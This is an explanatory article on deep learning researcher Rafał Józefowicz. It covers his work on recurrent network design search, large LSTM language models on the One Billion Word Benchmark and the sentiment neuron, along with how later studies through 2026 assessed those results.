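# Rafał Józefowicz: deep learning research at Google Brain and OpenAI

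## Who is Rafał Józefowicz, and how did he come to deep learning?

Rafał Józefowicz is a deep learning researcher who worked at Google in the mid-2010s and joined OpenAI in 2016, within months of its founding. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple numerical units whose connection strengths adjust to fit examples. He is known largely for three papers. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (2015), he, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever looked for better designs of recurrent network, the standard tool for text and speech at the time. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), he, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues trained large language models on a benchmark of about a billion words. He was then second author, with Alec Radford and Sutskever, of the 2017 paper that reported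 the "sentiment neuron", a single number inside a text-predicting network that tracked whether a review was favourable. His later work at OpenAI included a robot hand and a system that played the video game Dota 2.

Far less is on record about the man than about the papers.

### Contests, finance and the first papers

The main account of Józefowicz's background is two sentences in *Team update*, a note by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman welcoming new staff. Brockman wrote that Józefowicz started out in competitive programming and the finance industry, had spent a year and a half in deep learning, and had already produced the state-of-the-art language model. In competitive programming, contestants write programs to solve algorithmic puzzles under a time limit, and an automatic judge runs each program on hidden test data.

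Brockman doesn't say where Józefowicz studied, which financial firm he worked for, which contests he entered or how he placed, and these details remain undocumented. In the same note, he lists another recruit Marcin Andrychowicz's three gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for school pupils, but the introductions are very short, so the difference may not mean much. At least one other person at OpenAI took a similar route. The company's August team update introduces Filip Wolski, who had won both the olympiad and the ICPC, a contest for university teams, and had spent several years in high-frequency trading.

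Brockman most likely wrote his note in spring 2016. The language model he mentions appeared in February of that year, and he credits another recruit with much of the engineering on OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for training programs by trial and error that the company released in April. He probably wrote the note before the August update, which covers a different group of hires. Counting back eighteen months puts Józefowicz's start in deep learning at around autumn 2014.

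His publications fit that date. The earliest machine learning paper in *Rafal Józefowicz*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, is from September 2014 and does not use deep learning. He wrote it with Wojciech Czarnecki after the two had entered a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data analysis competitions. The organisers had simulated a network of 1,000 neurons and gave entrants only a record of its activity, in the form that calcium imaging would produce. In this technique, neurons glow more brightly when they fire. Entrants had to work out which neurons connected to which. Correlation between two neurons' traces is an obvious clue, but it can mislead, because their activity also rises and falls together when a third neuron drives them both.

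Czarnecki and Józefowicz used a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that vote on each case, and added information about the network's structure to the data from which the trees learned. They placed fifth of 143 entrants, 0.003 behind the winner in AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen absent one. The contest's page, *KAGGLE (leaderboard results)*, gives the winning score as 0.94161, which puts theirs at roughly 0.939, and dates the leading teams' last entries to 4 and 5 May 2014. A benchmark that used plain correlation had scored 0.873 on the public leaderboard. A deep convolutional network, a type of neural network that learns its own filters for patterns in the data, placed fourth. Czarnecki and Józefowicz's write-up appeared in the proceedings of PMLR's *Neural Connectomics Workshop* (2014), dated 15 September.

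The collaboration went on into 2015 and still had little to do with deep networks. Czarnecki, Jozefowicz and Tabor (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Linear Manifold for Learning Discriminative Low-dimensional Representation*, took up the problem of how to draw data that have too many dimensions to draw. The usual remedy is to project the data onto two or three well-chosen axes. Principal component analysis, the textbook method, picks the axes along which the data vary most, and ignores which class each item belongs to. The new method uses the class labels. It projects the items, estimates a smooth density for each of two classes, and adjusts the axes until the two densities are as distinct as possible. With p and q for the densities, the quantity to maximise is the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence:

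D(p, q) = log ∫p² + log ∫q² − 2 log ∫pq

The last term grows as the classes overlap less. The first two grow as each class becomes more compact, which tends to keep the boundary between the classes simple. D is zero if p and q are identical.

With a single class and a bell-shaped density estimate, the corresponding problem is to maximise entropy (a measure of spread). Principal component analysis solves it, so the older method is a special case of the new one. The three researchers also proved that, for densities on a unit cube, their measure of misclassification cannot exceed the square root of the overlap ∫pq. Separating the projected classes therefore also limits how often a classifier using the projection must go wrong. In their tests, the projections separated the classes much better than many popular linear methods did, but classification improved only in some cases.

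Józefowicz and Czarnecki, in that order, also wrote a companion paper the same month, *Fast optimization of Multithreshold Entropy Linear Classifier*. It is about the one-dimensional classifier that the manifold paper extends to more dimensions.

Czarnecki and the third author, Jacek Tabor, gave their affiliation as the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and Józefowicz gave his as Google, New York. The paper does not indicate that Józefowicz had studied at the Jagiellonian.

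### From Google to OpenAI

Józefowicz's start date at Google is unknown, but he was there by April 2015, when those two papers appeared. If Brockman's year and a half is accurate, Józefowicz took up deep learning about six months before the papers. He may have done so at Google or shortly before joining.

His papers soon changed subject. His study of recurrent network designs with Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever appeared that same year at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and Google included it in a list of its own research, *Machine Learning Algorithms and Techniques*. By February 2016, when the language-model paper appeared, he was affiliated with Google Brain, the company's deep learning group.

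He moved to OpenAI between that paper and Brockman's note. dblp lists him on two more papers with Google colleagues, from March and April 2016, one of which describes TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. But papers often come out after an author has left, so author listings can't establish the month he moved. Zaremba and Sutskever, with whom he had already published, had helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Working with them again is a plausible reason for his move, but that is a guess.

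### Two spellings and a possible namesake

His name appears in two main forms. The Polish spelling, Rafał Józefowicz, appears in the code that Czarnecki, Józefowicz and Tabor released for *Maximum Entropy Linear Manifold*. Many English-language papers drop the Polish letters and print Rafal Jozefowicz. The conference version of the manifold paper (Czarnecki, Józefowicz and Tabor, 2015) and dblp use a hybrid, Rafal Józefowicz. A search under one form may miss work under another.

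The bibliography also contains a paper that may not be his. *A H∞ approach to robust fault estimation of non-linear discrete-time systems* (2013), by Witczak, Korbicz and Józefowicz, addresses the control engineering problem of estimating a fault inside a machine from its measured outputs while keeping the influence of outside disturbances below a set limit. All three authors listed their affiliation as the Institute of Control and Computation Engineering at the University of Zielona Góra, in western Poland. This Józefowicz is also named Rafał, and dblp lists the paper with the deep learning work.

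Little besides the name connects the two. Neither Marcin Witczak nor Józef Korbicz appears on any other paper in the dblp list, the mathematics is control theory rather than machine learning, and Brockman mentions programming contests and finance but not engineering research. The same person could still have written one control paper and then changed fields, and Brockman was not writing a full biography. But a shared name is too weak as evidence to credit the deep learning researcher with the paper, let alone to conclude that he studied in Zielona Góra.

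### Recurrent networks, language models and perplexity

His best-known work concerns networks that read sequences. A recurrent neural network, or RNN, takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. This hidden state is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, and each number is a unit, or neuron. At every step the network computes a new state from the current item and the previous state:

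new state = tanh(W × current item + U × previous state + b)

W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh is a function that maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The network applies the same weights at every step, so it can process a text of any length. Any information from the beginning of a sentence that is still available at the end has to be stored in the state.

Recurrent networks are hard to train. Training traces an error back to the weights that contributed to it, which in a recurrent network means going back through every step and multiplying the error signal by some factor at each one. If the factor is typically 0.9, less than 0.00003 of the signal is left after 100 steps, and the network learns almost nothing about the distant past. If the factor is typically 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable.

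Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent design that eases the first of these problems. In addition to the hidden state, it keeps a second list of numbers, the memory cells, and controls them with gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. The forget gate sets what fraction of each memory cell is kept for the next step, the input gate sets how much new information enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content passes to the rest of the network. If a forget gate stays at 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original content remains after ten steps, compared with about 90 per cent if it stays at 0.99. An LSTM can therefore retain information for many steps if it learns to keep the forget gate close to 1.

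The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler alternative to the LSTM from 2014. It has no separate memory cells and only two gates. The update gate blends the old state with a newly computed candidate, so a unit that keeps 80 per cent of its old value takes 20 per cent of the new one. The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Unlike a GRU, an LSTM can keep all of its old content and add new content at full strength in the same step.

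A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words so far. After "she poured the tea into the", a good model gives "cup" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. Some language models predict smaller units than words. The model behind the sentiment neuron predicted one byte at a time, which for plain English means one character. A recurrent network suits the task because its state can summarize the text so far. No one has to label the training data, because the text contains the right answer at every step.

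Researchers usually score word-level models by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per word. The loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

where N is the number of words and p the probability given to each. Take a text of three words to which a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4: on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. The measure also punishes confident mistakes severely. If the third probability were 1/512 rather than 1/8, the perplexity would rise from 4 to 16, although the model had done no worse on the other two words. Scores are comparable only between models tested on the same text with the same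 vocabulary.

The language model by Józefowicz and colleagues that Brockman described as state-of-the-art lowered the best single-model perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard test set of English text, from 51.3 to 30.0. On a geometric average, it gave the correct next word about 1.7 times as much probability as the previous record holder had.

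## What did his work at Google show about recurrent networks and language models?

By 2015 the LSTM was the usual choice for sequence tasks, but researchers had added its parts at different times and for different reasons, and it was unclear whether it needed all of them. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Józefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever tested about 10,000 other designs to find out whether a much better one existed. Some did slightly better than the LSTM on some tasks, but none was best on every task. For general use, they recommended changing the starting value of the LSTM's forget gate. Józefowicz's 2016 language model used an LSTM with that starting value, but its record result came mainly from its size and from a method that reduced the computation needed to train on a huge vocabulary.

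### The forget gate's starting value

In a plain recurrent network, an error signal that grows as it passes back through the sequence is easy to handle. The training program scales down the gradient (the set of corrections to the weights) whenever it exceeds a chosen size. A shrinking signal is harder to handle because only the part of the gradient that concerns distant items fades. The gradient as a whole stays a normal size, and the network keeps learning from recent items.

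The LSTM avoids much of this by adding to its memory instead of recomputing it. If the memory after 1,000 steps is a sum of 1,000 changes, an error at the end reaches the first change as directly as the last. The update at step t is:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × j(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

Here c is the memory cell, j is the candidate new content, h is the output, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. Each gate takes a weighted sum of the current item and the previous output, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a), which gives a value between 0 and 1. The candidate uses tanh instead of the sigmoid.

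The LSTM equations in the 2015 paper differ from the standard version, which Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) set out in full in *LSTM*, so they are worth checking before copying. The 2015 paper gives tanh for the input gate (i) and the output gate, and a sigmoid for the candidate (j). Swapping the functions for i and j is harmless because the two appear only as a product. But an output gate with tanh can turn negative, which makes it a different network. The tanh there is probably a misprint.

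The argument about sums holds only while the forget gate stays at 1. Below that, the error signal passed back through the cell shrinks because it is multiplied by the gate's value at every step, as the stored content is. Most people started training with small random weights and a forget gate bias near 0, which sets the gate to about σ(0) = 0.5 and leaves about 0.001 of the signal after ten steps. With a bias of 1, the gate starts at 0.73 and about 0.04 of the signal remains, over 40 times as much. With a bias of 2, it starts at 0.88 and 0.28 remains.

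The three researchers credited the idea to Felix Gers, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins, who had recommended it in 2000 in the paper that introduced the forget gate. According to *Understanding LSTM*, a 2019 tutorial, the original reason was that a gate that starts near 1 stops the cell from forgetting before it has learned anything. Józefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever repeated the advice because many practitioners had not heard of it and could wrongly conclude that LSTMs were unable to learn long-range patterns.

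### Ten thousand designs

The search program kept a list of the 100 best designs, which began with only the LSTM and the GRU. At each step it either retested a design from the list with 20 new combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, or altered one to make a new candidate. It stored each design as a graph whose nodes were operations like addition, multiplication and tanh. It could alter a design by swapping one operation for another, inserting or deleting a node, or combining two earlier results. Most of these changes were small, but a few were drastic.

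A cheap test came first. The network had to read five letters and repeat them in order, and the program discarded any candidate that scored below 95 per cent, though it could try the design again later with other settings. About 1,000 of the 10,000 designs passed. They went on to three tasks:

- **Arithmetic:** read two numbers of up to eight digits, with random letters scattered among the digits, and write out their sum or difference.
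- **XML:** predict the next character in a series of nested tags with random names. To close a tag correctly, the network must still have its name in memory.
- **Penn Treebank:** predict the next word in a standard collection of about a million words of English.

For each task, the program divided the design's best accuracy by the GRU's. The design's score was the lowest of the three ratios, so a design that did well at arithmetic but failed at language still scored low. The program tested each surviving design with an average of 220 combinations of settings, and the whole search covered 230,000 combinations.

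The table below gives the best accuracy for each design. The last column gives the test perplexity of larger Penn Treebank models, with 20 million weights, that the researchers trained afterwards with dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not just memorise its examples.

| Design | Arithmetic | XML | Penn Treebank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 8.78% | 97.7 |
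| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 8.91% | 81.4 |
| LSTM, forget bias 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 8.95% | 79.8 |
| LSTM, no forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 8.81% | 100.8 |
| LSTM, no input gate | 75.1% | 41.4% | 8.66% | 85.1 |
| LSTM, no output gate | 86.7% | 42.1% | 8.93% | 82.3 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 9.07% | 91.7 |
| MUT1 | 92.1% | 47.5% | 8.97% | 94.6 |
| MUT2 | 89.7% | 47.3% | 9.04% | 90.2 |
| MUT3 | 90.7% | 46.5% | 9.16% | 89.5 |

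MUT1, MUT2 and MUT3 were the best designs from the search, and all three closely resemble the GRU. MUT1, for instance, computes its update gate from the current item alone, while the GRU also uses the previous state. MUT3 scored highest in the search, at 1.01, meaning that it beat the GRU by 1 per cent on its weakest task. MUT1 did better than the GRU on arithmetic and XML but slightly worse on Penn Treebank. It also had the best results without dropout on two music datasets that the search did not use, so its advantage was not just a product of selection.

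The researchers' main criticism of their own work was that the program never found designs very different from those it started with, and that a search long enough to do so would have taken too much computation. They concluded only that if much better designs exist, they are not trivial to find.

The search left out dropout because models that used it were too large and slow to test by the thousand. When the researchers added it, the perplexity ranking changed. The LSTM with a raised forget-gate bias did best, and all three new designs did worse than even the ordinary LSTM. Testing without dropout was therefore the wrong way to choose a design, at least for language modelling.

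Raising the bias improved the LSTM in every comparison in the paper, including those on music. The abstract's claim that this "closes the gap" with the GRU is slightly overstated, though. The LSTM overtook the GRU on arithmetic, but it made up just over half the difference on XML and about a quarter of the difference in accuracy on Penn Treebank.

The rows with missing gates are ablations, which remove a part to measure how much it matters. Without its forget gate, the LSTM did no better at arithmetic than a plain recurrent network. The input gate mattered less and the output gate least. Józefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever wrote that the forget gate was relatively unimportant for language modelling. The small drop in accuracy fits that claim, but removing the gate from the larger models raised perplexity from 81.4 to 100.8, which is worse than the plain network's.

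### What later tests made of it

Greff and colleagues did a similar study in parallel, with 5,400 runs on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. They changed one part of the LSTM at a time, and none of their eight variants improved on it significantly. They also found the forget gate critical. But removing the output gate significantly hurt speech and handwriting recognition, so the gate's low importance in the 2015 results depends on the tasks.

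Two years later, in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) asked whether newer designs were better than the LSTM or had just been tuned more carefully. They gave each design the same number of weights and used an automatic tuner to choose the settings. On Penn Treebank, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3 (lower is better), compared with 59.7 for a design called NAS and 62.2 for the human-designed recurrent highway network. An automated search had picked NAS from thousands of candidates for its results on that same dataset. Melis and colleagues treated differences of 1.0 or more as reliable. On a second dataset, the LSTM also beat NAS, 65.9 to 69.8.

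This is good evidence for the 2015 conclusion. It also shows that better tuning and regularisation helped far more than any redesign of the cell in either study. Józefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever's best LSTM had scored 79.8 on Penn Treebank with a similar number of weights, which is over 20 points worse.

The advice to set the bias to 1 became a common default, with some exceptions. *Improving LSTM-CTC based ASR performance in domains with limited training data* (2017) reports worse speech recognition results with this setting than with a small random bias. Accuracy levelled off early, and the automatic stopping rule ended training. The stopping rule, which the researchers later switched off, may be partly responsible for the worse results.

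A bias of 1 also helps only a little with tasks that need a long memory. A forget gate with a constant value f holds content for a typical span of 1/(1 − f) steps. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) points out that this is only about 3.7 steps for a bias of 1, compared with 2 for a bias of 0. Training can lengthen the span, but often doesn't. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) measured it in a language model trained on Penn Treebank and found that more than 90 per cent of units had spans under ten steps.

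Later schemes therefore choose the bias to suit the task. In chrono initialisation, which *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) credits to Corentin Tallec and Yann Ollivier, the user estimates the longest dependency in the data, T steps, and gives each unit a bias of log u, with u drawn evenly between 1 and T − 1. Since σ(log u) = u/(1 + u), each unit's span is 1 + u steps, so the initial spans are spread evenly from 2 to T. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) still calls the scheme popular. *Naju* (2026), which presents a new recurrent design with a default forget bias of 5 (a span of about 150 steps), reports that a bias high enough to start units too close to perfect retention can make early training less reliable.

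### A vocabulary of 793,471 words

In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz and colleagues used the One Billion Word Benchmark instead of Penn Treebank, which is so small that a model's main difficulty is to avoid memorising it. The larger benchmark has about 0.8 billion words of text and a vocabulary of 793,471. The researchers argued that many ideas that work on small datasets fail on large ones.

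The vocabulary makes the last stage of the model very expensive. The network gives every word w a score z(w), which measures how well the word's own list of numbers matches the current state, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over every word v in the vocabulary

With 1,024 numbers per word, the sum takes over 800 million multiplications for each word predicted.

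The team avoided most of that work during training with importance sampling. At each training step, the model had 2,560 words to predict. The program drew 8,192 other words at random, used the same sample for all 2,560 predictions, and trained the model to pick the true word out of the resulting 8,193. Common words turn up more often in the sample, which would teach the model to underestimate their probability, so the program corrected each score for how likely the word was to be drawn. Sampling reduced the work about a hundredfold, but only in training, since computing an exact perplexity still requires the full sum.

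A rival method, noise contrastive estimation, trains the model to classify each word separately as real or random. After one pass through the data, a mid-sized LSTM reached a perplexity of 60 with importance sampling and 97 with noise contrastive estimation. The gap narrowed with more training, and after 50 passes the perplexity was 43.7 with importance sampling and 46.1 with noise contrastive estimation.

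The team also reduced the number of weights needed to represent the model's input. A standard model stores a separate list of numbers for every word, which took 820 million weights here. The team replaced this table with a small convolutional network that computes the list from the word's spelling, and needed only 72 million. Such a model can also handle words that were not in its training data. For example, the list it computed for the misspelling "incerdible" was closest to the one for "incredible".

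| Model | Weights (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best single model | 20 | 51.3 |
| LSTM, 512 cells | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| LSTM, 2,048 cells | 0.83 | 43.7 |
| LSTM, 8,192 cells, no dropout | 3.3 | 37.9 |
| LSTM, 8,192 cells, dropout | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| Two-layer LSTM, 8,192 cells each | 1.8 | 30.6 |
| The same, input from spelling | 1.04 | 30.0 |
| Input and output from spelling | 0.29 | 39.8 |
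| The same, with a correction per word | 0.39 | 35.8 |
| Output one character at a time | 0.23 | 47.9 |

The best model had about a twentieth as many weights as the previous record holder, which combined a recurrent network with a huge store of weights for particular word sequences. Size still mattered, especially the size of the network's memory. Increasing the number of memory cells from 512 to 2,048 lowered perplexity by more than ten points but hardly changed the total number of weights, because most of them are in the vocabulary tables.

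Representing words by their spelling worked well for the model's input but poorly for its output. Words with similar spellings got similar scores even when their meanings were unrelated, so the model had difficulty distinguishing them. Learning a small correction for each word recovered some of the lost accuracy. Of the large models, the one that predicted the next word one character at a time had the fewest parameters and performed worst.

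Training used 32 graphics processors. A smaller LSTM beat the old record after two hours. The best model needed five days to reach a perplexity of 35, ten days to reach 32.5 and three weeks to reach 30.0.

The team also averaged the predictions of several models, which brought perplexity down to 23.7 from a previous best of 41.0. Ten LSTMs reached 26.1 by themselves. Adding an older kind of model, based on counts of word sequences, cut perplexity by a further 9 per cent, although the paper describes such models as being of limited benefit.

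The benchmark's sentences are in random order, so a model gains nothing by remembering the previous sentence, and a low perplexity is no evidence that it can follow a longer text. Fluent sentences could also be factually wrong. One that the team generated puts Hever Castle, which is in Kent, on Long Beach.

Researchers still use the dataset, but their results are rarely comparable with those from 2016. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) lists a perplexity of 22.83 for a transformer and 22.36 for its own model, both lower than the 2016 ensemble's. But those models work on lowercase text split into word pieces, which changes what perplexity measures. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a different measure, in which GPT-2, an older language model, scores the sentences that the new model writes.

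### Transformers, and a partial return

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, soon overtook the LSTM. It uses attention, which lets each position in a text draw directly on all the earlier ones, instead of carrying a state from step to step. In training it can process every position at once, whereas a recurrent network has to finish one step before it begins the next. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) give this difference as a key reason for the transformer's rapid success.

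They then removed the obstacle by treating all the steps of a sequence as one large system of equations. Their method starts from a guess at every state and corrects all the guesses together. Three rounds of correction were enough in their tests, and training ran up to 665 times as fast as step-by-step training. With 7 billion weights, their LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and their GRU 9.19. A transformer of similar size scored 9.55, and Mamba2, a recent recurrent design with a simpler, linear update, scored 8.62.

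So the LSTM's decline was due in large part to its poor fit with the hardware. However, Danieli and colleagues did not test the 2015 design unchanged. They removed the connections between units inside the recurrent layer to limit the computation required, and used other components from Mamba.

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, attribute more of the problem to the size of the memory. An LSTM's state is a list of numbers, while newer recurrent designs keep a table of numbers for the same number of weights. In the paper's experiments, networks with list-like states trailed the newer designs by about 20 points at finding facts in real documents. Their own design also uses a table and keeps a forget gate, which it computes from the current input alone. In a model with 7 billion weights that alternates recurrent and attention layers, this design improved perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 over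 a leading alternative whose recurrent state was three times as large. Such mixed models are now in commercial use.

### Automated design with language models

Researchers have also returned to automated search for recurrent designs, using language models instead of random mutation. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, had language models propose, review and program changes to existing designs. Their system produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them, and the best outperformed models such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks.

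The system in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is closer in outline to the 2015 search. It keeps a list of the 50 best designs, modifies one of the top ten, and tests candidates with little compute before training larger versions. Of 1,773 candidates, 105 beat the existing designs in a larger trial. The strongest mostly added gates and ways to route information between short-range and long-range memory.

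By October 2026, a search could involve far fewer trials. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra as a research team, each with a background in a different field. They trained 63 candidates, compared with thousands in the 2015 program. The best one beat its starting point in every category of test when scaled up to 1.3 billion weights. It is still recognisably the original design with a second, smaller memory added, so the 2015 complaint that new designs resemble the ones they came from applies here too.

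Liu and colleagues also ran a search that rewarded language modelling alone. The winning design was better at predicting the last words of passages from novels, but worse at reasoning and at retrieving facts from its context. Józefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever had guarded against such uneven results by scoring every design on its weakest task.

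## What was the sentiment neuron, and does the finding hold up?

At OpenAI, Józefowicz worked with Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever on a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units came to track whether a review was favourable, although the training never used the star ratings. Other researchers have since found a similar unit in their own networks, and a sentiment classifier can get most of its accuracy from that unit alone. But the other units hold much of the same information, and a classifier that leaves out the sentiment unit does about as well. In the transformers that replaced such networks, researchers have found that a pattern across many units represents sentiment.

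### Training on reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted to know why learning from unlabelled text had worked so poorly for whole sentences. Skip-thought vectors, a leading method, turned a sentence into a list of numbers that a classifier could use, but systems trained on labelled examples still performed better. Researchers had trained the method on novels but tested it on tasks such as judging product reviews. The three suspected that this mismatch was part of the problem and that the models were also too small.

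They therefore chose training text similar to the test data, using over 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes. The network was a single-layer multiplicative LSTM, in which the weights applied to the previous state depend on the current character. It learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trials. They trained it for one pass through the data, which took about a month on four graphics processors. The model reached 1.12 bits per byte, a perplexity of about 2.2 per character.

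To classify a text, the team let the network read it to the end and took the final values of the 4,096 memory cells, each squeezed by tanh into the range from −1 to 1. A logistic regression then combined them:

p(positive) = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆s₄₀₉₆ + b)

Here s₁ to s₄₀₉₆ are the final values and σ is the sigmoid function. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b but does not change the network.

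On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, this classifier was right 91.8 per cent of the time. The previous best was 90.2 per cent, from an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed 11 labelled sentences to match a convolutional network that had used 6,920, and 232 to match the ensemble. On a harder version of the task, with finer grades of sentiment, the model scored 52.9 per cent, slightly below the record of 53.6.

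### One weight among thousands

The unit came to light because of how the team fitted the classifier. They added an L1 penalty, which makes large weights costly:

loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

The constant λ sets the penalty for using a unit. A unit that improves the fit by less than its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. The classifier kept surprisingly few units, and when the researchers looked at the weights, one unit stood out.

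They then discarded the other 4,095 units and classified IMDB film reviews by whether this unit's final value was above or below a threshold. This classified 92.30 per cent of the 25,000 test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096 units. The single unit was more accurate than a strong older classifier trained on labelled word sequences (91.87 per cent), but less accurate than the best system at the time (94.09 per cent).

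As the network reads, the unit's value shifts sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", and it also shifts at the ends of phrases. In "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

The comparison by Radford and colleagues shows that the other units add little to what the sentiment neuron already provides. They concluded that nearly everything the model retained about sentiment was in this one neuron, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because the other units could contain the same information. An L1 penalty would tend to hide this duplication, since it usually puts most of the weight on the best of several units that carry the same signal.

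### Writing reviews with the unit fixed

A language model can also generate text. A program picks the next character at random according to the model's probabilities, feeds it back into the model, and repeats. The team generated reviews this way while holding the sentiment neuron fixed at 1 or −1.

The paper prints five samples for each setting. With the unit set to 1, the model generated reviews praising trousers and a hammock. With the unit set to −1, it generated complaints about broken products and wasted money, but one of these reviews opens with "Great little item" and then describes the difficulty of attaching it to a crib. The first version of the paper describes the effect as strong. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, submitted to the ICLR 2018 conference, calls it "noticeable" and notes that the negative reviews sometimes contain positive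 sentences. It suggests the training data may be responsible, since they contained more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. Neither version reports how often the intervention worked.

### The reported limits

The model did best on short texts that resembled its training data. On reviews from Yelp, which cover businesses such as restaurants, using ten thousand times as many labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point. With all 598,000 examples it reached 95.22 per cent, below the 95.64 per cent of a linear classifier that used short word sequences.

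Radford and colleagues offered several reasons for this plateau. Product reviews rarely discuss hospitality or location, so training did little to make the model represent them. The model read one byte at a time and seemed to rely mostly on the last few sentences of a long text. A simple classifier on top of a fixed network can also improve only so much, however many labeled examples it gets.

The model did less well on text other than reviews. In one test, it scored how closely two sentences were related in meaning. The sentences described pictures and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The model's scores had a correlation of 0.792 with the correct ones, compared with 0.868 for a network designed around sentence structure.

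### Why a single unit?

The researchers called this an open question and gave two tentative answers. The first is that tracking sentiment helps a model predict the rest of a review, which explains why the network would represent sentiment but not why it would do so in one place. The second is that the LSTM's gates act on each memory cell separately, which may lead individual cells to take on their own meanings. Earlier work had found LSTM units that tracked the position within a line or whether the text was inside a quotation.

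OpenAI's post goes further, describing the effect as "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict the next step of their input, though the evidence at that point came from one network.

For the ICLR version, the team trained a second model with a different parameterisation of the weights, and its best single unit scored 92.42 per cent on IMDB. João Carvalho, a master's student at the University of Freiburg, trained an ordinary LSTM with half as many units, stopping after 22 days and about 65 million reviews. One weight again stood out, and that unit alone scored 80 per cent on the Treebank, compared with 84.8 per cent for all 2,048 units together. Both scores were well below the original model's, but the gap between them was similar. The effect therefore does not depend on the multiplicative design.

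Carvalho also trained a network on Wikipedia articles and looked for parts of speech in its units. He could read some from a single unit, while others took several. This suggests that LSTMs represent some concepts, but not all, in a single unit.

### What happened when the unit was gone

Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest, of the Toronto software company Kira Systems, made the most direct challenge to the finding. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, they used the original network's published weights to train classifiers on all its units, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on all the other units without it. They also trained their own network and found a similar unit with the opposite sign, so high values indicated negative reviews.

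| Test set | All units | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews (Amazon) | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On the Treebank, accuracy rose, but only by about two sentences, which is too few to support the suggestion that the unit reduces accuracy there.

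Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron on the Treebank. Only about one random set in 41 would include that neuron, so its presence can't explain the result. They also removed units cumulatively, starting with those the full classifier weighted most heavily. Accuracy did not fall to the sentiment neuron's level until only about 100 of the 4,096 units were left.

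It is remarkable that one unit comes so close to matching a hundred. But the experiment refutes the idea that the rest of the network holds little information about sentiment.

They also tried to fool the classifier by adding a word to the end of every test text. Adding "Wonderful" reduced accuracy on the Treebank from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16 per cent. One extra word had little effect on accuracy for the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten positive words reduced it to 50.30 per cent.

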